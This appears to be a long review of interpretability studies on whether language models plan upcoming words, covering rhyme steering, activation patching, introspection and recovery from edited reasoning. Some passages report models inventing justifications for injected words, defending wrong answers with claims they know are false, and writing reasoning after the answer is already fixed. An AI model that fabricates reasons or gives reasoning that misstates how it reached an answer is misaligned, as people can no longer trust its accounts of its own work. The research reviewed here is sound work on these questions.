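A program checked the first condition. A Claude model judged the second, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 80 of 100 test examples. Most of its errors were accepting text that made no sense. For each model, the researchers judged the third condition by reading 100 examples that had passed the first two.

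When the target was "night", one story changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Steering toward "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the model wrote a whole phrase ending in the target rather than just inserting the target into the old sentence.

Larger models wrote the target word more often, and when they did, they were more likely to adapt the words before it, but their text was no more coherent. The 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of continuations, averaged over the three steering strengths, and the results depended heavily on strength. With too much amplification, the models put the word in sentences where it didn't fit or wrote only that word. Choosing a better strength for each word might raise the rate, though some features seldom produced their word.

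Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models plan by favouring common phrases that end in the target. This would explain both "in the night" and why the preparation covers only a few words. They are cautious about this account because it still depends mostly on reading examples.

Another of their story experiments shows that a model can aim for a word without preparing for it. When they amplified the features behind nouns like "accountant", the models often wrote the noun but less often put "a" or "an" in front of it. Features that help a model prepare for a word in one task may therefore do little to help it prepare in another.

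### Why the two groups disagree

The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement. Gemma-3-27B is among the strongest models that Maar and colleagues tested, and it is the only model in which Ma and Rui found that the rhyme depended on the state at the line break. Qwen3 models keep relying on the last word of the first line, and may have less need to settle the ending early. But the disagreement remains for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which both groups tested, because Maar and colleagues report regeneration scores above chance for those models too.

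The steering methods also differ in how often they produce the new rhyme. In most models, the vectors that Maar and colleagues used produced it about as often as a normal rhyme, while the features that Hanna and Ameisen changed produced it less often. When steering fails to install a target, we have no reason to expect the model to prepare for it. If Hanna and Ameisen's comparison included lines where steering failed, those lines would have hidden some of the preparation in the lines where it worked.

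The most important difference is probably whether the model has the first line in its context. In the regeneration test, only the words of the second line indicate the rhyme, so even a weak hint can raise the score. In the exchange of lines, the model also has the steered rhyme features at the end of the first line. If these are strong enough to decide the ending, the words in between will have little effect.

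Suppose the model, when steered toward "-ight", gives words in that family a total probability of 70% after the old line and 95% after the new one. If one such word is the most likely token both times, greedy decoding will produce an "-ight" rhyme both times, and a count of endings would show no difference even though the new words made the rhyme much more likely. Hanna and Ameisen used greedy decoding in most of their couplet experiments, so a count like theirs could easily miss a moderate amount of preparation. Comparing the probabilities would be more sensitive.

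The two groups also set different standards. Maar and colleagues ask only that the intermediate words make the goal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen want words that make room for the target, but they acknowledge that this is hard to measure in verse. In practice, they tested whether the new line suited the new rhyme better than the old line did. The rhyme was already available to the model from the first line.

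One of their story examples shows why they want more than a plausible context. A model introduced a new animal as "a small, curious fox". Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words without having chosen a fox. In verse, "Beneath the" could likewise lead to almost any rhyme, so a model that writes it has not prepared for its target or made it harder to reach.

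The two tests would be fairly easy to combine. One could take Qwen3's steered lines, remove their last words and the first lines that precede them, and measure the probability the model gives to the new rhyme. Comparing this with the same measurement on the original lines would show whether the new words carry information about the new rhyme. Restoring the first lines would then show how much that information matters when the model can also get the rhyme from them.

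### Which claims hold up

Both groups found that changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second. Among the Qwen3 models, this was clear only in the larger ones, while Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested. Both groups also found that the change affects the words before the rhyme in the second line. The comparison with random sampling supports this second finding fairly strongly for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but not for the two smallest Qwen3 models.

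The new words probably favour the new rhyme to some degree. The evidence for this comes mainly from the regeneration test. Chance doesn't explain the scores, and a shared subject seems unlikely to explain the steered ones. The exchange of lines doesn't rule out the effect, and the phrases in the story experiment also suggest it, at least in larger models.

Neither test supports the stronger claim that models build the whole line toward its ending. The clearest examples in open models, such as "golden light" and "in the night", involve only the last two or three words. A model could choose those words to fit the ending even if it looked up the rhyme only halfway through the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the words "like a" come earlier and seem to prepare for "rabbit", but the evidence is limited to individual examples, with no comparable count across many lines.

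The exchange of lines also shows that a steered Qwen3 model can reach a new target without rebuilding the line, because the words written for the original rhyme were only a minor obstacle.

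## What happens when the words change but the earlier plan does not

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's internal state and left its text unchanged. In ordinary use, the text more often changes while the earlier internal state stays the same. This happens when a sampler picks an unlikely token, a user puts words into the model's reply, or the model makes a mistake and has to continue. Any target the model had formed before that point is still in the cache and can influence later tokens. The work on forking tokens found that some of these departures change the outcome of a text and many don't, but outcomes alone don't show what happened to the target.

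### A wrong article before the planned noun

The smallest departure is a single word that doesn't agree with the planned next word. For example, the text may already have "a" when the model's planned next word is "accountant", which needs "an".

Hanna and Ameisen built two sets of sentences to study this kind of agreement. The first has 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, and the model has to choose "a" or "an" before naming the thing described. About three-quarters need "a". The second has 360 small subtraction problems about animals, in which the choice between "is" and "are" depends on how many animals are left.

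Without any interference, every Qwen3 model chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, but the two smallest always wrote "a". Of the models up to 14B, only the 14B model did as well on "an". Models of 8B and above always chose the correct verb, while smaller ones usually wrote "are" even when only one animal was left.

To see whether planning explained the successes, the researchers looked for features that represent the coming noun. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either it raised the score of the noun or its first few letters, or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. As described earlier, changing these features changed how likely the model was to write "an". The 4B and 8B models had far fewer of these features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". In those failures, the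 model may not have represented the noun strongly enough by the time it had to choose the article.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, models above 4B gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time, compared with the 30 to 40% reported earlier for the best models after a wrong one. The lower figure probably understates how often models kept the target, because the researchers only checked whether the next token matched the expected noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is a", this check would count both "bookkeeper" and "certified accountant" as failures, although the first replaces the target, "accountant", with a noun that fits the article and the second keeps it by adding an adjective.

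In the subtraction problems, every model gave the right number after the right verb. The small models that wrote "there are 1 dog" could therefore work out the answer but hadn't used it to choose the verb. Only the 14B and 32B models often failed to give the right number after a wrong verb.

The 8B model always chose the right verb when the verb wasn't forced, but like the smaller models, it kept the right number after a wrong verb. Better planners therefore don't always give up their plans more easily. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the largest models are more sensitive to grammatical agreement, which would fit the re-estimation view. People rarely write "there is 3", so a forced "is" is strong evidence that the next number is 1, and a model that has learned this well would be more likely to abandon its sum.

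When a model gives the right answer after a wrong word, it may have worked out the answer again from the prompt. One could test this by suppressing the noun features on the last word of the prompt, forcing the wrong article, and seeing whether the noun still appears.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

A model might repair its text more easily if it could detect words it had not chosen. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do this. The prompt gave the model a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it brought to mind. The researcher then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

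A model could do this in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge that "bread" is an unlikely response, or it could consult what it had computed before the reply, including the word it was about to write. To test which one the model used, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's internal state on the tokens of the sentence, without changing the text. The vector was the model's state when asked to talk about bread, minus its average state for 100 other words.

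With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. Instead, it claimed to have meant the word and invented a reason. In one published example, the model began to defend "bread" but then backed away from its explanation as bizarre. Lindsey still counted this as accepting the word.

The full test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with another Claude model judging whether each reply disowned the word. Several checks make a trivial explanation less likely:

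- A vector for an unrelated word served as a comparison, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.
- Adding the "bread" vector after the reply, on the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect.
- The researcher also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the vector had simply overwritten it. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence correctly and also name the word injected over it, provided the vector was not too strong.

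Lindsey ran the test on nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and on variants trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, but many of the others showed smaller ones. In Opus 4.1, the vector worked best slightly past the middle layer. In a separate experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected concept. It detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only when the vector was added about two-thirds of the way through the network. Vectors at that depth had no effect in the "bread" test, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

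The study used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and models don't encounter injected vectors in training. A vector for "bread" may also carry other meanings. The Claude models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to reveal the cause. Lindsey describes the ability in general as highly unreliable.

Another possible explanation is that the vector changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence now seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a reasonable response, and the model could accept it by judging afresh whether it fit. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out. Lindsey allows for a spectrum between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention. The experiment supports the more modest claim that some models use their earlier states to judge whether a word was theirs.

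The experiment doesn't show that models then return to the old plan. The follow-up question asked only whether "bread" was intended, not which word the model would have written instead. A model could recognise that it didn't intend "bread" and still go on writing about bread. One could ask the model which word it intended and compare its reply with its usual answer to the same sentence.

### The same question in an open model

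G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using states from real prompts, which avoids the problem of artificial vectors. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, prefilled the start of its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone had prefilled its answer. Then they replaced the cached keys and values for the question with those from the prompt "Describe haggis". The answer stayed the same.

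In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected a short prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the replacement, this fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own food and the researchers swapped in the cached states for "Describe haggis", it wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight subject areas, though the timing of the swap mattered in some.

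The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. So the model seems to compare its answer with the cached question only when it has to report on the answer. G. and Lindsey take the cached states to contain the model's intention. But the states for "Describe haggis" also contain the word "haggis". The model may just be checking whether its answer fits the cached question, and an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis.

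Models also react to foreign words without being asked. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The entropy H is the average surprise the model should expect from its next token, so it measures how uncertain the model is. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed texts and found an approximately linear relationship:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β,

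where H′ is the entropy after the added token and a is positive. A token that is more surprising than expected therefore makes the model less certain about what comes next. In ordinary text β is close to zero. In the chat format it is strongly negative, so the model becomes more certain as long as nothing unexpected happens.

They could also raise the model's uncertainty by steering it along directions that represent surprise. But the model's verdicts about prefills did not depend on these directions. Applying only the part of the swap that lay along them did not change the verdicts, while applying the remainder reproduced the full effect. A strange word can therefore make a model's predictions less certain through one mechanism while the model's report on the word depends on another. Greater uncertainty might make it easier for the model to find a new route or pick a new target, but these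 experiments measured only uncertainty, not whether an answer about haggis returned to the food the model had planned to choose.

Other researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge such results require. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen-32B could detect a concept injected only into the cached states of an earlier turn. The detection showed in the model's token probabilities, even though its written answers denied it by default. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injected concepts accurately, but questions whether they represent their own states or merely respond to irregularity. Responding to irregularity might be enough for replanning, since a model can detect that a word is odd without representing what it had planned to write.

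### Defending a mistaken start

Models sometimes justify a mistake instead of correcting it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then an explanation containing at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had often made claims they could recognise as false, to support an answer they had already written.

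In these cases, the model seems to have written its explanation to fit the answer it had already given. It isn't clear that this answer replaced a better one, though. The model produced the wrong answer itself, and being able to check a claim afterwards doesn't mean that it had planned the right answer when it started. Both models are also several generations old.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for the same pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 8B. It compares the chance of an unsupported claim (U) after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one (S):

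RR = P(next is U | this is U) / P(next is U | this is S).

A ratio of 1 would mean that one wrong claim doesn't make the next more likely. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 with model size. Part of this reflects topics the models know little about, where most claims are wrong. Counting only answers that contained both right and wrong claims lowered the range to 1.08 to 1.71, but every value was still reliably above 1.

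These ratios don't prove that the first error caused the second. A model may have good information about a person's career but poor information about their childhood, in which case two false claims about the childhood will appear together. Inserting a false claim into an otherwise sound answer would be a better test. Researchers have done something similar with models that write out their reasoning.

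### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

A model may settle on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied this in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

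Probes were trained to predict the final answer from the model's state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

They then kept everything up to the colon and changed the reasoning after it. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

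| Task | Probe AUC | Answer changed after removing the reasoning | Answer changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning usually left the answer unchanged, but misleading reasoning often changed it. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can change it.

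In the first two rows, the probes could read the answer almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned most answers about anachronisms and relatively few about social acceptability. How clearly a target shows up in a model's internal state is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will keep to that target when the text contradicts it.

An unchanged answer after an ellipsis doesn't prove that the model used the early state, either, because the question is still there and the model can answer it again when it reaches the end. The results for logical deduction suggest that this happens. Gemma 2 2B's early state predicted its answers only weakly (AUC 0.69), but removing the reasoning changed just 2% of them.

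In another experiment, Cox and colleagues steered the models toward the opposite answer at every token the models wrote. The models often gave that answer, and their reasoning went wrong in different ways. One model asserted that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the steered answer. Another correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged that same claim implausible. Its answer followed its internal state rather than the text it had just written. But the steering continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the model toward "yes" or "no" directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

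The same methods worked much less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Except on anachronisms, its early state predicted its answers considerably less accurately than in the other models, and steering changed its answers hardly more than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models determine most of their answers while they write. Boppana and colleagues found much the same in DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions. A model that works this way may have no early answer to return to when its reasoning goes wrong.

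### Errors placed in written reasoning

Recent reasoning models nevertheless recover well from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut off a model's reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, altered it, and let the model continue eight times. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

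The edits included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and the start of an unrelated argument. Most models recovered from nearly all of them. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with a chance to reason after each one.

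In one example, a 14B model was solving for a two-digit number when the researchers inserted a sentence about bias in machine learning. The model started writing about facial recognition but soon wrote that it had gone off track and returned to the original problem.

Expressing doubt about earlier text seems to help models recover. About 15% of sentences did this in undisturbed reasoning. The share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The researchers also tried adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. When the edit inserted an unrelated opening 10% of the way through the reasoning, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points on average. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point, perhaps because the models already checked such steps.

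The most consistently harmful edit was a paraphrase that contained no errors. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword all of the reasoning so far, which kept its content but removed most of the hesitation. The reasoning models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. They usually stopped much sooner and made more mistakes. Whether a model recovers from a departure can therefore depend on the style of the surrounding text as well as its content.

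Recovery also costs time. After a paragraph from Wikipedia, the models' reasoning grew by between 53% and 665% on average, depending on the model.

One experiment suggests that recovery doesn't depend on a plan the model formed while writing. The researchers edited one model's reasoning at the 30% mark and gave it to a different model to finish. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when the weakest model had written the beginning, compared with 99.3% when QwQ-32B had written it. The weakest model recovered in about two-thirds of cases, whichever model had written the beginning. QwQ-32B hadn't written the other model's text, so it had no plan from writing it to return to, but the problem statement and most of the earlier steps were nearly always enough for it to recover.

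Training may partly explain the contrast with the snowballing results. When von Recum and colleagues tested whether models could find the first mistake in someone else's multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time and QwQ-32B 90% of the time. But the recovery rates come from problems that all nine models could solve comfortably, and the edits usually left much correct reasoning in place. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which reasoning models struggled to recover from a misleading start to their reasoning.

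### A changed word in a line of verse

The high recovery rates above are weak evidence of how often a model recovers when writing rhyming verse. A reasoning model may have hundreds of sentences to recover, but a model writing a line of verse has perhaps five words left after a mistake and can't write "Wait" and start again.

A direct test would leave the first line and the line break unchanged, force an unexpected word into the second line, and track the planned ending from there. None of the verse experiments described so far did this. The closest is Hanna and Ameisen's exchange of lines, in which Qwen3 models often returned to the original rhyme. Jacopin also found lines that kept their rhyme after opening with an injected word, which also suggests that the rhyme can survive a disturbance. Both results could have occurred without a stored plan, because the rhyme sound was still available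 in the first line. In the exchange of lines, the models also had only the last word left to write, so they had little opportunity to find a new route.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B would be better subjects, since both seem to store something about the next line's ending at the line break. Suppose Haiku has planned "night" and written "and hoped that". One could force "someone" as the next word, let the model finish the line many times, and count how often it ends in "night" rather than "light" or another rhyme, then repeat the test with the "night" features suppressed at the line break. If "night" became much rarer, the stored target must have survived the forced word in the first test. If the endings stayed the same, the model was probably choosing them from the first line and the new words.

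Forcing the unexpected word at different points would show how many words the model needs to get back to its planned word. With five words left, it could build a new phrase that leads to "night", but with only one left, it has to either write "night" whether or not it fits or choose a different word.

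## How long a changed target lasts, and when the old one returns

A target installed at the line break has to last until the end of the line, often six to eight words later. It usually did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 70% of lines ended in the word that researchers had injected. When Jacopin tried much the same intervention on small open models, the model usually wrote the injected word immediately, as the first word of the line, and the injected word didn't determine the rhyme at the end.

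### Steering with one word left to write

Jacopin's September 2026 study used the base versions of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. It used six public transcoders, and all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

In the Haiku study, researchers found the features for "rabbit" by tracing backwards from the model's output. Jacopin had no tools for doing this with the open transcoders and started from the features instead. Jacopin's method compares the vector each feature writes with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, keeps the features that point most strongly to an English word, and groups those words by sound using a pronouncing dictionary. It found 287 usable features in one of Gemma's transcoders.

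The first experiments used four-line poems that stop one word short. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the last line breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around", intervening on one token at a time. This had no effect at the line breaks, but at the last token of the prompt it raised the probability of "around" from about 0.000005% to 48%. A similar intervention in Llama raised the probability of "that" to 85%, but in the Qwen3 models the injected word's probability never reached 1%.

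So the change worked just before the rhyme word, whereas in Haiku it had worked only at the line break. Controls suggest that this position's effect isn't specific to rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features, 25 of 30 also had their largest effect there, each measured on the word it promoted most, though none raised that word's probability above 0.3%. A vector added at the last token has the most direct path to the next word, whether or not that word is a rhyme.

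### Steering while the model writes a whole line

A model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break before the last line, steered the model there and let it write the whole line. The experiment used three of the four models, and Gemma was run with two different transcoders. Each model wrote lines without steering, with suppression alone, with injection alone and with both, for a total of 8,640 lines. The table compares the lines written with both suppression and injection to those written without steering.

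| Model and injected word | Steered lines that open with the word | Steered lines that end in its rhyme | Unsteered lines that end in its rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, "around" | 703 of 720 | 38 of 720 | 21 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, "can" | 366 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "that" | 470 of 540 | 4 of 540 | 0 of 540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, "myself" | 1 of 180 | 2 of 180 | 0 of 180 |

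Across the four rows, the injected word appeared in 1,545 steered lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. Jacopin gives "Around the beach he soon found out" as a typical line. It opens with the injected word and still ends with the rhyme needed to fit the poem.

Jacopin's code recomputed the text for every new token and reapplied the change at the line break each time, so later positions could attend to the injected state throughout the line. The state still had no clear influence on the rhyme.

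The experiment also tested whether Gemma would still write the poem's own rhyme after being forced to start a line with an unusual word. Even without steering, Gemma wrote that rhyme in only 220 of 720 lines (31%). Steering it toward "around" lowered the count slightly, to 188 (26%). Injection without suppression lowered it to 164, a statistically clear drop overall, but the direction of the change differed between the four poems. Repeated words did not increase significantly, and the lines shortened from 7.4 to 6.1 words on average.

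### Recounting the apparent successes

The rise from 21 to 38 lines in the "around" experiment was nominally significant (p = 0.03) by the measure Jacopin had chosen in advance, but that measure may overstate the effect of steering. Models tend to repeat words already in their text, so a line that opens with "Around" may end in "around" again, and the original measure counts this as a new rhyme. Jacopin recounted the lines under five stricter rules, three of which the table shows.

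| Rule for counting a line as ending in the new rhyme | Unsteered lines | Steered lines |
|---|---|---|
| Any last word in the "-ound" group | 21 | 38 |
| The last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| "Around" does not appear before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| "Around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Removing the lines that end in "around" leaves 23 against 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the strictest rule, no steered line qualifies, while the unsteered model produced lines such as "Her father was nowhere to be found." Jacopin concludes that steering removes the "-ound" endings the model would have written on its own.

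That conclusion goes too far. Because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around", only 17 could have counted under the strictest rule. At the unsteered rate, fewer than one of those 17 would be expected to end in "-ound", so finding none means very little. The recount is best read as showing that steering made no clear difference to the rhyme in either direction. Jacopin labels the recount exploratory because it was not originally planned.

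The experiment was large enough to rule out anything like Haiku's 70% success rate. Jacopin calculates that it would have detected a new rhyme even if it had appeared in only about 6% of lines for "around", where chance endings were common, or about 1.3% for "can".

### Replacing the whole state at the line break

Jacopin also used activation patching on Gemma 2 2B because, unlike all of these tests, it doesn't depend on having found the right features. The poems in each pair were identical up to the line break after the third line, except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin copied the model's state at that line break from one poem into a run on the other, and the model then wrote the fourth line.

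The model produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines when the state was replaced at every layer, in 10 when it was replaced one layer at a time, and in 4 without patching. Neither increase is statistically significant, and the test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The model kept its own rhyme in about 30% of lines, with or without the patch.

The patch did carry some information. Patched lines opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. The two poems' states at the line break also differed measurably, so those states encoded which word ended the third line. But the rhyme several words later did not depend on that information.

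If the line break doesn't carry the rhyme, the "out" in "he soon found out" probably comes from the third line of the poem, which is still in the model's context. The old rhyme would then return because the model retrieves it from that line again rather than restoring a stored target. Jacopin didn't trace this route, but it would match what Ma and Rui found in most of their larger models.

The patching result covers a single model, because Llama rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of this form. Jacopin says the tests did "not recover" a plan at the line break, and avoids saying they rule one out. An earlier version of the paper stated as a finding that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin kept improvisation only as the simplest explanation.

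### An earlier claim that commitments are irrevocable

Five months earlier, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) made a claim that seems to conflict with this. The paper uses "prolepsis" to mean a pattern in which a model commits to a decision early, certain attention heads sustain it, and nothing later corrects it.

"Early" here refers to the network's layers, and the claim is that later layers don't reverse decisions made in earlier ones. The composition test instead checks whether a target still matters several words later. A decision that no layer reverses could still have no influence on the next word.

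The most direct evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin first raised the probability of "around" to 0.457 at the last token of the prompt. He then added a feature for "back" at the same token, in the last three layers only and at up to twice the strength. "Around" rose slightly to 0.509, and "back" reached only about 1 in 70,000. An attention head in layer 21, which Jacopin believes helps carry the plan, didn't change its behaviour.

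This evidence is weaker than it appears. The head in layer 21 runs before the correction begins in layer 23, so the correction could not have affected it. The push toward "around" also continued through the layers where Jacopin added "back". The test shows that one injected vector outweighed another, but it is little evidence of whether a model can revise its own choice.

In a second experiment, Jacopin tested factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, using 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects. Replacing the state at the words naming the subject with the state from the other prompt changed 22.5% of predictions in the first four layers, 17.6% in layers 9 to 12, and none of 596 in the last four. Jacopin takes this to mean that the model's decision is irrevocable by the thirteenth of its 16 layers. But the model may have copied what it needed to a later token by then, much as Gemma-3-27B seems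 to copy a rhyme to the line break. Changing the original after that would have no effect, even if the model could still revise the copy.

Jacopin also suggested that committing to a rhyme takes more than 16 layers, because the 26-layer Gemma rhymed more reliably than the 16-layer Llama. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training data.

In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction to the paper. The first version had called the last token of the prompt "the planning site", as though it corresponded to the line break in Haiku. Jacopin now accepts that the experiments reproduced only the finding that a single position matters, and that the position was a different one. Some of the reported feature activity was also an artefact, because the code read the model's state after the MLP instead of before it. Jacopin now presents the idea about depth as a hypothesis.

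The September experiments weaken the original claim further. Random features also have their largest effect at the last token, so a peak there isn't evidence that the model has committed to a rhyme. In April, when patching at the last token failed to produce the intended rhyme, Jacopin concluded that such methods could not detect planning. But when a better-controlled patch at the line break failed in September, Jacopin took that as evidence that the plan isn't there.

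### Returning to the question while steering continues

In the verse experiments, researchers changed the model's state at only one token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models at every token the models wrote, and one model still sometimes returned to its original topic.

Five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered 38 requests for explanations, on topics from mathematics to housekeeping. As each model answered, the researchers amplified a feature for an unrelated concept at one layer. A Claude model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100 for how well it answered the question without straying to the steered topic. The researchers set the strength for each feature so that first attempts would average 30.

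In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by talking about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second. The steering still affected the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

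Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures leave out answers that drifted back to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure that would include such answers, but dropped it because it gave gradual shifts much higher scores than human judges did.

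The model might have been recovering an answer it had planned, or it might have noticed that its text no longer matched the question. To test whether the text alone could prompt a restart, the researchers gave the same model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as a prefill, without steering. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction. Steering made corrections rarer and less likely to succeed. In matched runs with steering, the model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded, compared with about 95% without steering.

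This doesn't rule out an earlier plan. The researchers steered only the answer's tokens, which left the model's states for the question intact in both conditions. If the model began planning its answer while reading the question, that plan was still in the cache. One could test for this by replacing any state that carries the plan while keeping the words of the question available, but a plan for a whole explanation would be much harder to locate than a planned rhyme.

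Staying on topic after the correction is harder to explain. For 447 successful corrections, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text, all written under steering. Answers with no prefix scored 8.7. Continuations of a sensible passage, which was about as long as the correction and had been written without steering, scored 30.4. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore seem to account for nearly half of the improvement over 8.7. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal response to the steering. Selection may also contribute, because the researchers chose these episodes because they had improved, but did not filter the continuations in a similar way.

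There is some evidence that internal features contribute to correction. The researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. However, the group is mixed, with about half the features more active in off-topic text and half less active.

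Models can restart more often without becoming better at correcting themselves. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had a similar effect.

Most of this evidence favours rereading. The original target was a topic stated in the question, so the model could return to it without having kept an unwritten plan. A planned rhyme word such as "night" appears nowhere in the text until the model writes it, so the 3.8% rate is a poor guide to how often an abandoned rhyme word would return.

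### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a different result

Jacopin estimates that the models in that study are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The closest comparison of sizes is within the Gemma 2 family, where Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by steering the 9B model at the line break, but Jacopin could not do so in the 2B model. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning for a coming noun increases with model size in Qwen3. But Ma and Rui found almost no dependence on the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. A model may need to be a certain size to store a rhyme target at the line break, but size alone evidently isn't enough.

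The trend may not hold among the smallest models either. With matching transcoders, Qwen3-0.6B responded more strongly to steering than Qwen3-1.7B did. But both effects were tiny, and a difference in transcoder quality could explain the gap.

The way Jacopin chose features probably explains why the injected word appeared at the start of the line. A feature selected because it points to "around" will tend to make the model write "around" next, and the next word after a line break starts the new line. In Haiku, the features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, so suppressing them removed something the model was using. But Jacopin's features were inactive at the token where steering worked, so "suppressing" them there only added another vector.

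Better features might not have changed the rhyme results. The patching test, which used no features, also failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Ameisen found their features by tracing circuits, as the Haiku study did, and still saw little planning in Qwen3's couplets. But the choice of feature can greatly change the effect of steering, so a failed steering experiment is weak evidence on its own. In Qwen3-0.6B, one injected feature made the target 3.5 times as likely, while another made it nearly 34,000 times as likely.

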